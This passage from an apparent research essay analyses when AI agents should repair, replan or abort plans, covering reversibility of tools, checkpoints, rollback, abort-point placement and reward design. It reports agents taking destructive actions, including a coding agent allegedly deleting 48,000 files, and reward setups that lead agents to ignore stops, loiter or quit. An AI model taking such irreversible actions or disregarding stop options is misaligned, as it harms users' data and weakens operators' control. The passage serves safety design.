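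Deeper damage makes repair less attractive but does not affect the value of a fresh plan. If a fresh plan is worth more than the abort payoff, the agent should therefore repair damage below some threshold depth and replan above it. If a fresh plan is worth less, the agent should repair shallow damage and abandon the plan after deep damage.

In Tewari's main illustration, a 30-step plan is worth 40, and replanning subtracts 3 from that value and changes the plan by 24 units. At a stability price of 0.25 per unit of change, a fresh plan is worth 40 − 3 − 6 = 31. A repaired plan is worth about 38 if 20 percent of the steps are damaged and about 28 if 80 percent are. The agent should switch from repairing to replanning when about 65 percent of the steps are damaged. If nobody relied on the plan and the stability price were zero, it should switch at 32 percent. Above a stability price of about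 0.67, repair is better than replanning at any level of damage.

The treatment of abandonment is less convincing. Suppose W is 30 and the stability price rises to 0.4. A fresh plan is then worth only 27.4, less than W, so the agent repairs damage up to about 66 percent and gives up beyond that. But the formula leaves out how giving up affects other people, and the delivery firm would lose more if the migration were cancelled than if a few of its steps changed. Unless W already includes such losses, a higher stability price makes the agent quicker to abandon the people the price is supposed to protect.

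Tewari works for Omega Venture Partners, a firm that invests in AI, and he discloses that it may hold investments that the paper's themes could affect. He computed his figures from the model and did not measure real agents. A separate program tested the propositions for a single disruption in 1.6 million evaluations and found no violations. This is good evidence that the algebra is right, but the program could not test whether real agents and their users face costs of the form the model assumes.

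### How far one broken step spreads

The effective depth depends on how the steps are connected. When one step breaks, the agent has to recheck every later step that relies on it, directly or through other steps. If each step is equally likely to break, the expected number of steps to recheck, counting the broken one, is

1 + R(G)/n

where G is the diagram of which steps depend on which, and R(G) is the number of pairs in which one step depends on the other.

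In a plan whose ten steps form a single chain, the first step has nine others depending on it, the second has eight, and so on down to the last, which has none. That makes 45 dependent pairs, so one break affects 1 + 45/10 = 5.5 steps on average, counting the broken step. If the same ten steps form two independent chains of five, each chain has 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 pairs, and the average falls to 1 + 20/10 = 3 steps. With no dependencies, the average is 1.

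With a stability price of zero and the costs in Tewari's illustration, the agent should repair when the damage reaches less than 32 percent of the plan. In the single chain, only a break in one of the last three steps meets that condition, while in the two-chain plan a break in the last three steps of either chain does, or six steps out of ten. Arranging the work in parallel therefore doubles the number of breaks the agent should repair.

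Some steps have to be done in order. For example, the company cannot delete its old database before checking the copy. But an agent could copy and check customer records separately from orders, so that faulty dates in the orders would not delay the customer records too.

The formula gives a worst case, because the steps that relied on a cancelled flight can stay as they were if the agent finds a replacement that lands at the same time. The formula is also exact only when a single random step breaks. If several break at once, their affected steps may overlap, so adding the separate figures gives an upper limit.

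### When nobody relies on the plan

A repaired plan can be worth keeping even if a fresh one would be better on its own merits. Tewari shows that this is right when the stability price is at least

σ*(d) = [Δ(d) + c_R(d) − c_P] / (n[δ_P − δ_R(d)])

σ* is the fresh plan's advantage, before counting its effects on others, divided by the extra change it would bring. In his illustration, when damage reaches half the steps, σ* is about 0.12, only 0.3 percent of the plan's value. The agent should keep the worse plan if each unit of change harms other people by more than σ*.

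If replanning becomes free, the figure rises to about 0.27. If the stability price is also zero, the threshold for replanning falls to zero, and the agent should replan after every disturbance, as long as replanning is better than giving up. Under these assumptions, the only reason to keep a damaged plan is that other people rely on it. As language models reduce the effort of planning, Tewari expects agents to discard their plans constantly unless designers penalize the changes.

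This conclusion holds only if "free" means that the new plan costs nothing to produce and also works. Tewari's appendix allows for plans that fail, and even a small chance of failure matters. With an abort payoff of 20 and a stability price of zero, a new plan that costs nothing but fails one time in ten is as burdensome as a reliable plan that costs 2. Language models may write plans for almost nothing long before those plans are reliable enough to count as free. Small faults are also an exception, because if repairing them is free and leaves the plan just as good, the agent has no reason to replace it.

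Tewari traces the stability price to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in the 1980s that intentions are a form of commitment. On Bratman's account, people settle on plans partly so that others can coordinate with them, and partly because they have limited time to think and cannot weigh every option again at every moment. The second reason would apply even to someone living alone, but it disappears in Tewari's limiting case, which assumes that replanning takes no time or effort.

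A developer has to decide what the stability price should be and whose losses it should cover. An agent trained only on its own results has no reason to count the afternoon a customer spends rearranging meetings. Using the same price for every change might not work well, because moving a surgeon's operating time affects many more people than moving a private reminder. Tewari calls a constant price per change an approximation.

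Sometimes most of the burden of revising a plan is the same however small the change, for instance because a manager must approve every new version. This fixed burden does not affect the choice between repairing and replanning, since the agent bears it either way, but it does give the agent a reason to leave a slightly faulty plan alone.

### Carrying on with a plan one would not start

Dixit's firms stayed in business at prices too low to have tempted them to enter, and an agent part-way through a task is in a similar position. Suppose the migration has no half-way check and its chance of success falls to 60 percent. A company that has not begun should not start, because it would expect to lose 10, but an agent already half-way through should continue, because continuing is worth zero and stopping would cost 5. The same holds for any chance of success between 58 and 64 percent.

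The agent continues because it could finish without the company spending the same 10 again, and because stopping would cost 5. The 10 already spent does not itself affect the decision, although from outside this may look like the sunk cost fallacy. To tell whether it is, an operator can ask what it would cost to stop now and resume later. If stopping and resuming were both free, there would be no reason to continue with a plan that was not worth starting.

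Tewari extends his model to repeated disruptions. The plan drifts away from the facts, and at each step the agent can continue, repair, replan or abandon. When every revision reduces the payoff, the best policy is to revise only when the mismatch exceeds a certain amount. Like Dixit, he calls this hysteresis. The abort payoff can be negative in this version, as it is in the migration, whereas he assumed it was at least zero in the version for a single disruption.

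Tewari also assumes that each repair makes the plan harder to run and to change, and he calls the accumulated burden "patch debt". In the case he plots, each repair adds 0.09 to the cost of every later period, and a complete rebuild costs 3.8, including its effect on other people. After five repairs the plan costs an extra 0.45 per period, so a rebuild would recover its cost in about nine periods, ignoring discounting. The best policy is usually to repair a few times and then rebuild, but if the burden of old repairs levels off at a low enough figure, it may be best to keep patching forever. The model leaves out repairs that tidy up the plan, which could reduce the debt.

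Operators can measure patch debt by counting how many times an agent has repaired a plan since the last rebuild. Six repairs may justify a review, even if each one was sensible. The right threshold will differ between tasks, and nobody has measured it for deployed agents.

Surprisingly, in 22 of the 25 sets of assumptions computed, more frequent disruptions made the agent tolerate more mismatch before revising. Tewari attributes this to a repair being worth less if something else will soon break. Older experiments seem to suggest the opposite. In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff compared "bold" agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with "cautious" ones, which reconsider at every opportunity. The agents scored points in a simulated grid by reaching holes before they disappeared. Bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted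 time thinking, but cautious agents did better when it changed quickly.

The two results are compatible because they involve different penalties. A cautious agent incurs a penalty for thinking again, and may then notice a better target or see that its current one has gone. Tewari's agent already knows how bad the mismatch is and incurs a penalty for changing the plan. In a fast-changing environment, it may be right to check the plan often but rarely change it.

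Checking can also be wasteful, for the same reason some warnings were worthless in the migration. If the agent already knows the damage is too deep to repair, it should replan or abandon the task without checking. Tewari uses this to defend the common rule "always replan", but only for tasks where damage is predictably deep and a fresh plan is worth having.

### How much of a plan survives a revision

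The theory assumes that repair changes much less of a plan than replanning does, and experiments support this. *Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006) compared replanning from scratch with a program that adapts the existing plan. Tewari reports that in one set of these tests, on a delivery problem with drivers and trucks, repair changed 8.9 percent of the original plan's first-step actions and replanning changed 66.0 percent. He also reports that the advantage of repair grew with the size of the problem, as his model predicts when the burden of replanning grows with the whole plan and the burden of repair grows only with the damaged part.

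Those experiments changed the starting conditions before the plan began, but most agents run into trouble later. Goldman, Kuter and Freedman (2020), in *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning*, extended the method to disturbances during execution. Across more than 700 problems in three domains, repair again took less computation than replanning and kept more of the old plan. Goldman et al. consider stability especially important when people are involved, because radical changes in response to trivial disturbances confuse users.

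*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of fixing travel plans after flights, hotels or attractions had become unavailable. It used 500 cases with one disruption and 200 with two or three at once. In full replanning, a language model extracted the traveller's requirements and a solver built a new itinerary. In repair, a program reused the structure of the old plan without a language model. In editing, a language model changed the old itinerary directly. Successful repairs and edits kept about 86 to 92 percent of the itinerary, compared with 57 to 65 percent for replanning.

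Part of this gap exists because the replanner was not instructed to stay close to the old itinerary. A planner that preferred small changes would presumably keep more. But the gap remains when the methods are compared on the same trips. On the 346 single-disruption cases that both the repair program and the replanner with its strongest language model solved, repair kept 93 percent and replanning kept 65 percent.

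Keeping more of the plan did not always mean succeeding more often. With one disruption, the strongest replanner solved 485 of the 500 cases and the repair program solved 484. With several disruptions, the strongest replanner solved 93 percent and the repair program 89 percent, but replanners with the other two language models solved about 85 percent. Twelve of the 200 repair attempts reached the five-minute time limit. Tewari's model allows for a pattern like this, since deep damage and a strong replanner both favour replanning, but he placed the results on his diagram by judgement and did not fit the model to them.

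These experiments support the assumption that repair changes less, but they don't help set the stability price, because none of them measured how much trouble the changes caused a traveller or a partner. A developer would have to estimate that from its own users, for example from how long they spend rebooking meetings after an agent changes a trip.

Yuan and colleagues also included 125 trips that no revision could fix, because the traveller had insisted on a hotel that was no longer available. The correct response was to report the conflict and stop. The repair program and the strongest replanner did so every time, as did the editing method with two of its three language models. With the third model, the editing method did so only 48 percent of the time.

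## What makes a stop possible: reversible actions, checkpoints and rollback

An agent that reports a conflict before it has booked anything loses almost nothing by stopping. If it has already bought the flights, stopping prevents further purchases but does not cancel the tickets. The abort payoff therefore depends on what the agent has already done, because stopping does not undo earlier actions.

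When a person outside the system holds the abort, some damage is especially likely to be done before the stop, because people react slowly. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, the coding agent Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. If it deleted them at a steady rate, an operator who stopped it after 30 seconds would still have lost about 14,000. How serious that loss is depends on whether copies exist elsewhere.

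### What an agent can rewind

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, distinguish an agent's internal state from the state of the world. The internal state, which they call epistemic, is the text the agent works from, such as its instructions, its reasoning and the results it has seen. A program can always rewind it by deleting the later text. The world state is whatever the agent has changed outside itself, and often nobody can rewind that. If the migration agent deletes the old database and a program then rewinds only the agent's text, the database is still gone, but the agent plans as if it were there.

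Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes by their effect on the world:

- Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. (Programmers usually use the word more broadly, for any action that has the same effect done twice as done once.)
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse. An agent that creates a file can delete it.
- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further action leads to an acceptable state, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee or sending a correction after a mistaken email.
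- Irreversible actions have no remedy, or only a prohibitively expensive one. Examples are a settled payment and the deletion of the only copy of some data.

If a user changes a request in a way that conflicts with a compensable action the agent has already taken, someone has to bear the burden of compensating for it, however well the agent plans. If the action is irreversible, the agent cannot fully satisfy the new request. Both points follow from the definitions, so they are only as reliable as the labels on the actions. Developers can reduce both problems by adding cancellation functions to tools, making actions reversible by default and putting irreversible steps later in the plan.

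Their measure of a task's flexibility is less convincing. They take the share of available tools that are idempotent or reversible, and infer from it how many actions in a plan can't be undone or safely repeated. But a migration agent with one deletion tool among its ten might use it once or at every other step.

They also tested how far back an agent should go when a user changes a request midway. In 1,008 simulated runs with the language model DeepSeek-V3, on tasks such as arranging a trip, returning to just before the earliest conflicting action wasted 0.78 completed actions per run, while undoing everything and starting again wasted 11.41. The results were of similar quality, scoring 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5, compared with 1.99 when the agent ignored the change. Returning to the earliest conflict still wastes some work, because it undoes every later change to the world, including those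 that don't conflict. For example, if the traveller wants a different flight, the agent also cancels a museum booking it made after booking the original flight, even if the museum visit would have fitted the new one.

### How many tools have an undo

Agents increasingly use outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 such tools, including some for the payment company Stripe and the code-hosting site GitHub, into five levels.

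| Level | What recovery requires | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the tool changes nothing | 333 (62.1%) |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put the earlier state back exactly | 31 (5.8%) |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost, leads to an acceptable state | 18 (3.4%) |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 (7.3%) |
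| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | 115 (21.5%) |

Most of the tools don't change anything, so they need no undo. Of the 203 that do, 115 (57 percent) make changes that can't be reversed. These are counts of tools, so they don't measure how often agents take irreversible actions.

R3 has no counterpart in Zhai and colleagues' four classes, and it matters for who has the power to stop an agent. An agent that has locked a user out of an account can decide to stop, but an administrator may have to restore access. An agent that stops itself can therefore leave the clean-up to someone else.

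R4 includes sending content to outsiders, even if the agent can delete the message afterwards, because the recipients may already have read it. A developer that withdraws a released model faces a similar problem with copies that people have downloaded.

Waghmare and Sufi count a state as exactly restorable only if there is a complete record of the earlier state, the agent can write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. A backup alone guarantees none of these conditions. Antipov reported the loss of a live database whose backups were only partial, so they failed the first condition.

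The labels are drafts written with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed a sample and gave 148 ratings: 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and six were lower. This was not an independent check, because an AI proposed most of these ratings and he approved them in batches. The sample also deliberately included every tool at R1 and R2, where disagreement is probably most likely. Still, the draft put 31 of the sampled tools at R1, while his ratings put only two there, so an agent's operators should be especially suspicious of a claim that they can restore something exactly.

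### When an undo erases someone else's work

Restoring an earlier state can do harm if other people have kept working. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on four text files. In each, a program edited the file, a second writer changed a different paragraph, and then the copy saved before the program's edit was restored. This erased the second writer's work in all four files.

They also tried two methods that were more careful. One restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit. If someone had, this protected their work but left the agent's mistake in place. The other compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, and removed only the agent's edit. That worked when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When they were on the same line, the program left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

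The database test is more worrying, because the damage was harder to see. The agent created a table, another writer added a row to it, and the undo deleted the whole table, including the new row. The database then looked as it had before the agent began, so comparing it with the starting state would not have revealed the loss.

The tests used small artificial files and databases, and the later edits always came one at a time, so we can't infer from them how common such losses are. But they show why an abort payoff can fall while the agent does nothing. The longer customers use the new database, the more of their orders could be lost by going back to the old one.

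### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved state that the agent can return to. It has to include everything that must stay consistent, such as files and the memory of running programs. *DeltaBox* (2026), which describes a system for saving and restoring the isolated computers on which agents work, explains that restoring only the files leaves a running program with file contents in memory that no longer exist on disk, while restoring only the program leaves it working with files that have changed since its state was saved.

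In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that saves the agent's text and the files in its working folder each time the model makes a decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the text and files from that point and adds the note. The agent can therefore abort part of a plan on its own and try again.

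In a test on 82 engineering tasks, each with five to twelve requirements, GPT-5.4 agents that could only carry on completed 62.2 percent of the tasks, while those that could rewind completed 87.8 percent. In a separate test starting from 50 failed runs, carrying on rescued 8 percent of the runs and rewinding rescued 30 percent.

Among versions of the system with parts left out, the worst rewound the agent's text but not the files. It completed only 43.9 percent of the tasks, fewer than agents that never rewound. The version without the note completed 51.2 percent, presumably because the agent often repeated its mistakes. The version that rewound only the files, so that the agent kept the text of the failed attempt, completed 65.9 percent.

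One task shows how checkpoints make aborting more useful. An agent had to repair a software library for astronomical images, then build a catalogue without changing six deliberately damaged test files. Building the catalogue with the wrong setting overwrote those files. An agent that carried on could not recreate them. One that restarted from the beginning got the files back but lost its repairs, and it failed after 26 restarts. The agent with checkpoints returned to just before the catalogue step, kept its repairs, and finished the job.

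However, an automatic checker described the first unmet requirement to the agents after each submission, and most real tasks have no such checker. The improvement was also smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, where rewinding raised the success rate from 78.7 to 83.1 percent.

AgentRewind cannot undo network requests or anything else outside the working folder. Restoring a program does not bring back what it has already sent out, which computer scientists call the output commit problem. *ACRFence* (2026) describes a further problem peculiar to language models. Many services prevent accidental repetition by recognising duplicate requests, but a restored agent tends to word its request differently the second time, so it may pay the same invoice twice.

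### Compensating actions

For effects outside the agent's own files, the usual method is the saga, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced for databases in 1987. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply it to groups of language-model agents. The designer divides a task into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ and pairs each with a compensating action C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ. If step j fails, the system runs

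C_{j−1}, …, C₂, C₁

in that order. If an agent has booked a hotel and then a train, and the flight booking fails, it cancels the train and then the hotel. The order runs backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones. SagaLLM also records which steps depend on which, so that it can work out which later bookings a failure affects. That would spare the museum visit in the earlier example.

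Others can see a saga's intermediate steps and be affected by them before they are undone. Another traveller may have lost the last hotel room while the agent was holding it, and cancelling does not help that person. Some actions also have no compensating action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives sent emails as an example and warns that when several agents act at once, compensating for one agent's work may require coordination with the others. For example, if one agent cancels a delivery that a second agent has built a schedule around, that schedule fails.

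### Transactions

Databases use a stricter arrangement, the transaction, in which either all of a group of changes take effect or none do. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents that repair faulty cloud services. The system records the current state before a repair. The agent then runs at most 20 commands, and the system measures the fault's severity by counting alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines. If the fault is no worse than before, the system keeps the repair. Otherwise a separate program undoes the commands in reverse order, and the agent can try something else.

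STRATUS blocks any command that can't be undone, or replaces it with one that can. For example, instead of deleting a file, it moves the file to a backup disk. This takes little extra work and makes an irreversible action reversible, as long as nobody empties the disk too soon.

In a test on 13 repair problems using the 2024 model GPT-4o, STRATUS solved nine. Agents limited to one attempt solved two, and agents that could retry without first undoing the failed attempt solved three, so most of the benefit came from combining undoing with retrying. STRATUS took longer, about 812 seconds per problem compared with 73 for a single attempt. Thirteen problems are too few to estimate the benefit precisely, but the difference between three and nine is large enough to take seriously.

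In one example, the severity score rises from 12 to 18 during a repair and ends at 9. An operator who halted the agent midway would leave the service in a worse state than if the agent had never started. A stop button for this kind of agent should therefore either trigger the undo or wait until the transaction ends. The wait would be fairly short because each transaction is limited to 20 commands.

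The developers fixed the rule for keeping or undoing a repair in advance, so the agent cannot decide for itself to keep a bad one. In that respect, the stop is closer to one controlled from outside than to one controlled by the agent. The guarantee assumes that the undo is exact and that no other agent changes the system in the meantime. It also covers only what the severity score measures, so a repair that silently lost customer data could pass.

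Where no undo exists, a system can delay the action. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes an agent's file changes in a separate copy and holds its messages and other outside requests in an outbox. The system examines the whole task before releasing anything. In one test, an agent ran a clean-up command inside a folder it was allowed to change, but the command would have deleted far too many files. The deletions existed only in the copy, so the system was able to discard them.

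Across 45 risky tasks, ordinary agents carried out the harmful action every time, existing defences prevented it in 14, and Cordon prevented it in all 45. The same team built the system and the tests, so this result probably overstates how well Cordon works. An outbox also can't help when the agent needs an answer before it can continue. It can hold back a confirmation email until the end, but not a flight booking whose reference number the hotel requires.

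Few agent systems seem to have any of these protections. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, calls rollback the rarest capability.

### Where abort points belong

The calculation for the database migration shows where to put an abort point. Suppose a warning appears with probability w, continuing after a warning is worth C, and stopping gives the abort payoff A. If the agent always continues when there is no warning, the abort point is worth

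w × max(A − C, 0)

In the original example, w is 0.31, C is about −93.5 and A is −5, which gives the same 27.45 as before. An abort point before the check comes too early for any warning, so w is zero and the point is worth nothing. An abort point after an irreversible step has a lower A. The best place for an abort point is therefore after the information arrives and just before the irreversible step it bears on.

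Now suppose the agent is short of disk space and deletes each batch of old records as soon as it has copied them. If it stops at the half-way check, the company has to rebuild the old database from the new copy and its backups. Assume that this costs 80, instead of the 5 it costs to stop when the old database is intact. All the other figures stay the same, including the loss of 150 if the agent completes a migration that fails. The abort point is then worth only

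0.31 × (−80 + 93.5) ≈ 4.2

Moving the deletion to the end of the plan, after the switch, brings the option value back to 27.45 without any other change to the plan. The gain is the probability of a warning times the reduction in the cost of stopping, or 0.31 × 75 = 23.25. If the half-way check costs 10, as the last section supposed, it is worth having with the late deletion but not with the early one.

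The company can do even better by keeping the old database until live orders have revealed any faults, because it can then also use the late stop from the earlier calculation, at a cost of 60.

| When the agent deletes the old records | Option value | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| While copying | 4.2 | 19.2 |
| Immediately after the switch | 27.45 | 42.45 |
| After live orders have revealed any faults | 32.85 | 47.85 |

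The last change adds 5.4, so the company should pay up to that much to keep the old system a little longer. Once enough time has passed for any faults to appear, further delay brings no new information. It only adds storage costs and leaves an extra copy of the customers' data that could be stolen.

The order of steps matters when one step destroys something another needs. In a task that Zhuang and colleagues describe, an agent must remove leaked passwords from a software project's history and recover work that teammates lost when someone deleted their branches. The lost work survives only in old records that a thorough removal of the passwords would permanently delete, so the agent can do both jobs only if it recovers the work first.

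An agent forbidden to take any irreversible action cannot finish the many useful tasks that end in one. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar restriction in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Its program blocked any change that it could not find a good enough way to undo. Across six models and three kinds of business, average task scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations. Four weaker models improved on the airline tasks, but the score of the strongest model on the shop tasks fell from 0.38 to 0.17. The scores don't measure how much harm the blocking prevented, so it may still be worthwhile where mistakes would be very serious.

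Asking a person first is less drastic, and it gives someone outside the system the option to abort exactly where, according to the formula, that option should be. But it can cause many interruptions. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 ordinary recorded runs and found that their system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. People who face that many requests may start approving them without reading.

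A company can give the agent fewer irreversible things to do. Antipov describes the loss of the live database as a lesson in the damage unrestricted permissions can lead to. The migration agent can copy the database, check the copy and switch to it without permission to delete the old one. If the company reserves that permission for an employee, the deletion needs only one approval, and the employee can wait until the live orders have come through correctly.

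## How reward-maximising planners treat stops they control

An abort point just before an irreversible step helps only if someone uses it. If the migration agent controls the abort and chooses its actions to maximise expected return, it will stop whenever it expects more reward from stopping than from continuing. Its decision therefore depends heavily on how its designers score a stop, a success and a failure.

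The basic result is reassuring. Give the agent one more action, stopping, and change nothing else. Every policy it could follow before is still available, since it can simply never stop. If Π is the old set of policies, Π′ the larger new one and J(π) the expected return of policy π, then

max J(π) over Π′ ≥ max J(π) over Π

This is the earlier argument that a right without a duty cannot hurt a lone decision-maker, applied to whole policies instead of single choices.

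The result describes the best policy, though, which a learner may not find. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) let simulated robots choose when to return to a starting position. In the Humanoid task, a human-shaped figure has to avoid falling over, because it can rarely get up again. Every algorithm did considerably worse when it controlled the resets than when the simulator reset the figure automatically, even though it could have matched the simulator's rule if it had discovered it. One ended with a lower score than random movements get with automatic resets.

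"Best" here also means best by the agent's own reward, so an agent that uses its abort option perfectly in that sense can still be using it badly by the company's standards.

### The quitting rule

Suppose the agent has reached the last abort point and puts the chance of success at p. Let G be the gain from success, L the loss from failure, c the cost of the remaining work and A the abort payoff, all as the reward function counts them. Continuing is worth pG − (1 − p)L − c and stopping is worth A, so the agent should stop when

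p < (A + L + c) / (G + L)

In the database migration, G is 100, L is 150, A is −5 and the remaining work costs nothing, so the agent should stop when the chance of success is below 145/250, or 0.58. If the remaining work cost 10, the threshold would be 0.62. As before, the 10 already spent does not affect the threshold.

The threshold changes with what the designers put into the reward:

| What the reward counts | G | L | A | The agent stops when the chance of success is below |
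|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 | 150 | −5 | 0.58 |
| Everything except the clean-up after a stop | 100 | 150 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Only the company's 50 of the loss, not its customers' 100 | 100 | 50 | −5 | 0.30 |
| Success, and the clean-up after a stop, but not the loss from failure | 100 | 0 | −5 | −0.05 (it never stops) |
| Success only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 (it never gains by stopping) |

Leaving the clean-up out of the agent's reward makes little difference here, but leaving out the loss from failure makes a large one. In the fourth case, the designer penalises the agent for the mess it leaves when it stops but not for the damage when it fails, so the agent will finish a migration even when its own information shows that the migration will fail.

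If the agent can also stop later, the value of continuing includes that option. A late return to the old database reduces the loss from failure from 150 to 60, which lowers the half-way threshold to 55/160, or about 0.34. An agent that overlooked the later stop would abandon migrations worth continuing, those with a chance of success between 0.34 and 0.58.

The rule also uses the agent's own estimate of p. If the true chance is 0.4 but the agent believes it is 0.7, the agent will continue even with a perfectly designed reward.

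### When only success scores

A simple way to score an agent's work is to run a test at the end and give 1 point if the result passes and 0 otherwise. Failing and stopping then both score 0, so an agent that maximises its expected score will continue whenever it has any chance of success. If a migration has a 23 percent chance of success after a warning, continuing has an expected score of 0.23 and stopping scores 0, so the agent continues. If success is impossible, the agent is indifferent and still has no reason to prefer stopping.

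For this learner, the abort option is worthless. The check and the stop still work, but the agent never uses them, so the value of the company's plan falls from 42.45 to 15, the same as with no abort point. If the check costs 10, the company pays that for nothing. An engineer who saw the same warnings and could stop the migration would recover the full 27.45, because the engineer's decision doesn't depend on the agent's score.

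Discounting does not solve the problem, because a distant success is worth less than one today but still more than zero. A penalty for further work helps a little. If the penalties for the remaining steps total 0.05 points, the agent will quit when its chance of success is below 5 percent, which is still far below 58 percent.

The same thing happens in question answering, where the equivalent of stopping is to say "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved that a test-taker who gets 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else should never abstain, whatever it believes about the answer, because some answer has a chance of being right and giving it has a higher expected score than abstaining. They then looked at ten influential benchmarks for language models. Nine used this kind of grading, including SWE-bench, in which a model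 has to write a software patch that passes a set of tests. The tenth gave partial credit for "I don't know", but its rubric might still rank that response below a fair answer with invented facts.

Kalai and colleagues argue that this grading helps explain why language models still make things up after developers have trained them not to. The proof shows what an ideal test-taker would do, not how much of actual models' guessing comes from grading. But the incentive is clear, and it matters more for agents than for exam candidates, because a failed migration loses people's orders while a wrong exam answer harms nobody.

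The proposed remedy is to subtract points for errors. If the instructions say to answer only when more than t confident, a wrong answer should lose t/(1 − t) points, which is 1 point at a threshold of 50 percent and 9 at 90 percent. This is the quitting rule with a gain of 1, an abort payoff of zero and no remaining cost. To make a migration agent stop when its chance of success is below 58 percent, the company could give it 1 point for success and 0 for stopping, and subtract about 1.38 points for failure. The 1.38 is 145/105, the loss from failing rather than stopping divided by the gain from succeeding rather than stopping.

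Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the instructions, because one model can then be the best at every threshold. Otherwise, a cautious model will look bad on some tests and a bold one on others. For agents, this would mean stating in the task description how bad a failure would be. Whoever assigns the task usually knows this better than whoever designed the training.

Another approach is to reward models for reporting their uncertainty accurately. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes training in which a model gives a numerical confidence with its answer. The reward combines a correctness score with a Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome. Training on correctness alone often makes a model's confidence less accurate, while this method improved the accuracy of both its answers and its confidence estimates.

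It does not, by itself, give the model a reason to stop. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap. A model that honestly reports a confidence of p then expects

p − p(1 − p)² − (1 − p)p² = p²

which is never below zero, so answering is still at least as good as a stop that scores zero. What the method does produce is a number that somebody else can use. An operator who receives an honest "23 percent" can apply the 0.58 threshold and stop the migration, even though the agent would have carried on.

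### Rewards for every step

Designers often add a small reward or penalty at every step, for example to keep a robot upright or to hurry a slow agent. This can change how readily the agent stops far more than they intend. A terminal state is worth zero, so whether stopping is better than continuing depends on the rewards the agent would receive if it continued.

At a discount factor of 0.95, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, and a penalty of 1 at every step is worth −20. An agent that receives 1 per step should therefore refuse any ending worth less than 20. If it instead loses 1 per step, with no prospect of anything better, it should accept any ending with a penalty of less than 20, including one that wrecks the task.

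If episodes never end, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't affect behaviour, because it changes every policy's return by the same amount. If episodes can end, the total added depends on how long they last. For example, an agent whose job takes ten steps and brings a reward of 5 on the last one can finish, quit at once, or loiter forever.

| Constant added to each step | Finish | Quit at once | Loiter |
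|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −4.87 | 0 | −20 |
| 0 | 3.15 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | 11.18 | 0 | 20 |

With no constant, the agent does the job, and with a bonus of 1 it loiters. If a designer adds a penalty of 1 to make the agent work faster, it quits without doing any work.

The designer can fix this by treating the end of an episode as an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave, and adding the constant there too. Each ending then receives an extra 20 or −20, adjusted for when it comes, which restores the original ranking. In this example, the designer would have to give a quitting agent −20 at once to keep the penalty of 1 from changing the ranking.

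Researchers in imitation learning ran into this problem without choosing any constants. In one common method, a discriminator learns to tell an expert's actions from the agent's, and the agent's reward depends on D, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an action came from the expert. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, pointed out that the usual reward formulas each have a fixed sign. The reward −log(1 − D) is always positive, so the agent gains by prolonging the episode, while log(D) is always negative, so the agent gains by ending it.

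In one example with three states, the expert goes from the first to the second and then to the goal. An agent can instead go back from the second state to the first before finishing. The step back earns nothing, because the expert never takes it, but the agent then collects the reward for the first step a second time. With the example's reward values and a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route returns about 0.77 and the detour about 1.06, so the agent learns to delay reaching the goal.

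The sign of the reward alone can produce some of the expert's performance. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot with a discriminator that had learned nothing and gave 0.5 for every action. The reward was therefore a positive constant, yet the robot reached about a third of the expert's score, because staying upright is most of what matters in that task. When a robot arm had to touch a block as quickly as possible, the same positive formula failed completely, even with 600 expert demonstrations. Their method, which learns a reward for the absorbing state from the expert's behaviour, succeeded on the arm tasks.

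That solution does not distinguish finishing a task from abandoning it, which is the purpose of an abort payoff. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), which calls the tendency to end episodes early "termination bias", objects that a task may have several endings and only some of them count as completing it. The absorbing state of Kostrikov and colleagues is the same however the agent reached it, so a finished migration and an abandoned one would share one learned value for everything that follows.

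Designers usually cut training episodes off after a fixed number of steps. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) distinguish two cases in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. If the task itself has a deadline, the agent should know how much time is left. If the cut-off exists only for the convenience of training, the learner should count its estimate of what the final state would have been worth had the episode continued, rather than treat the cut-off as an ending worth zero.

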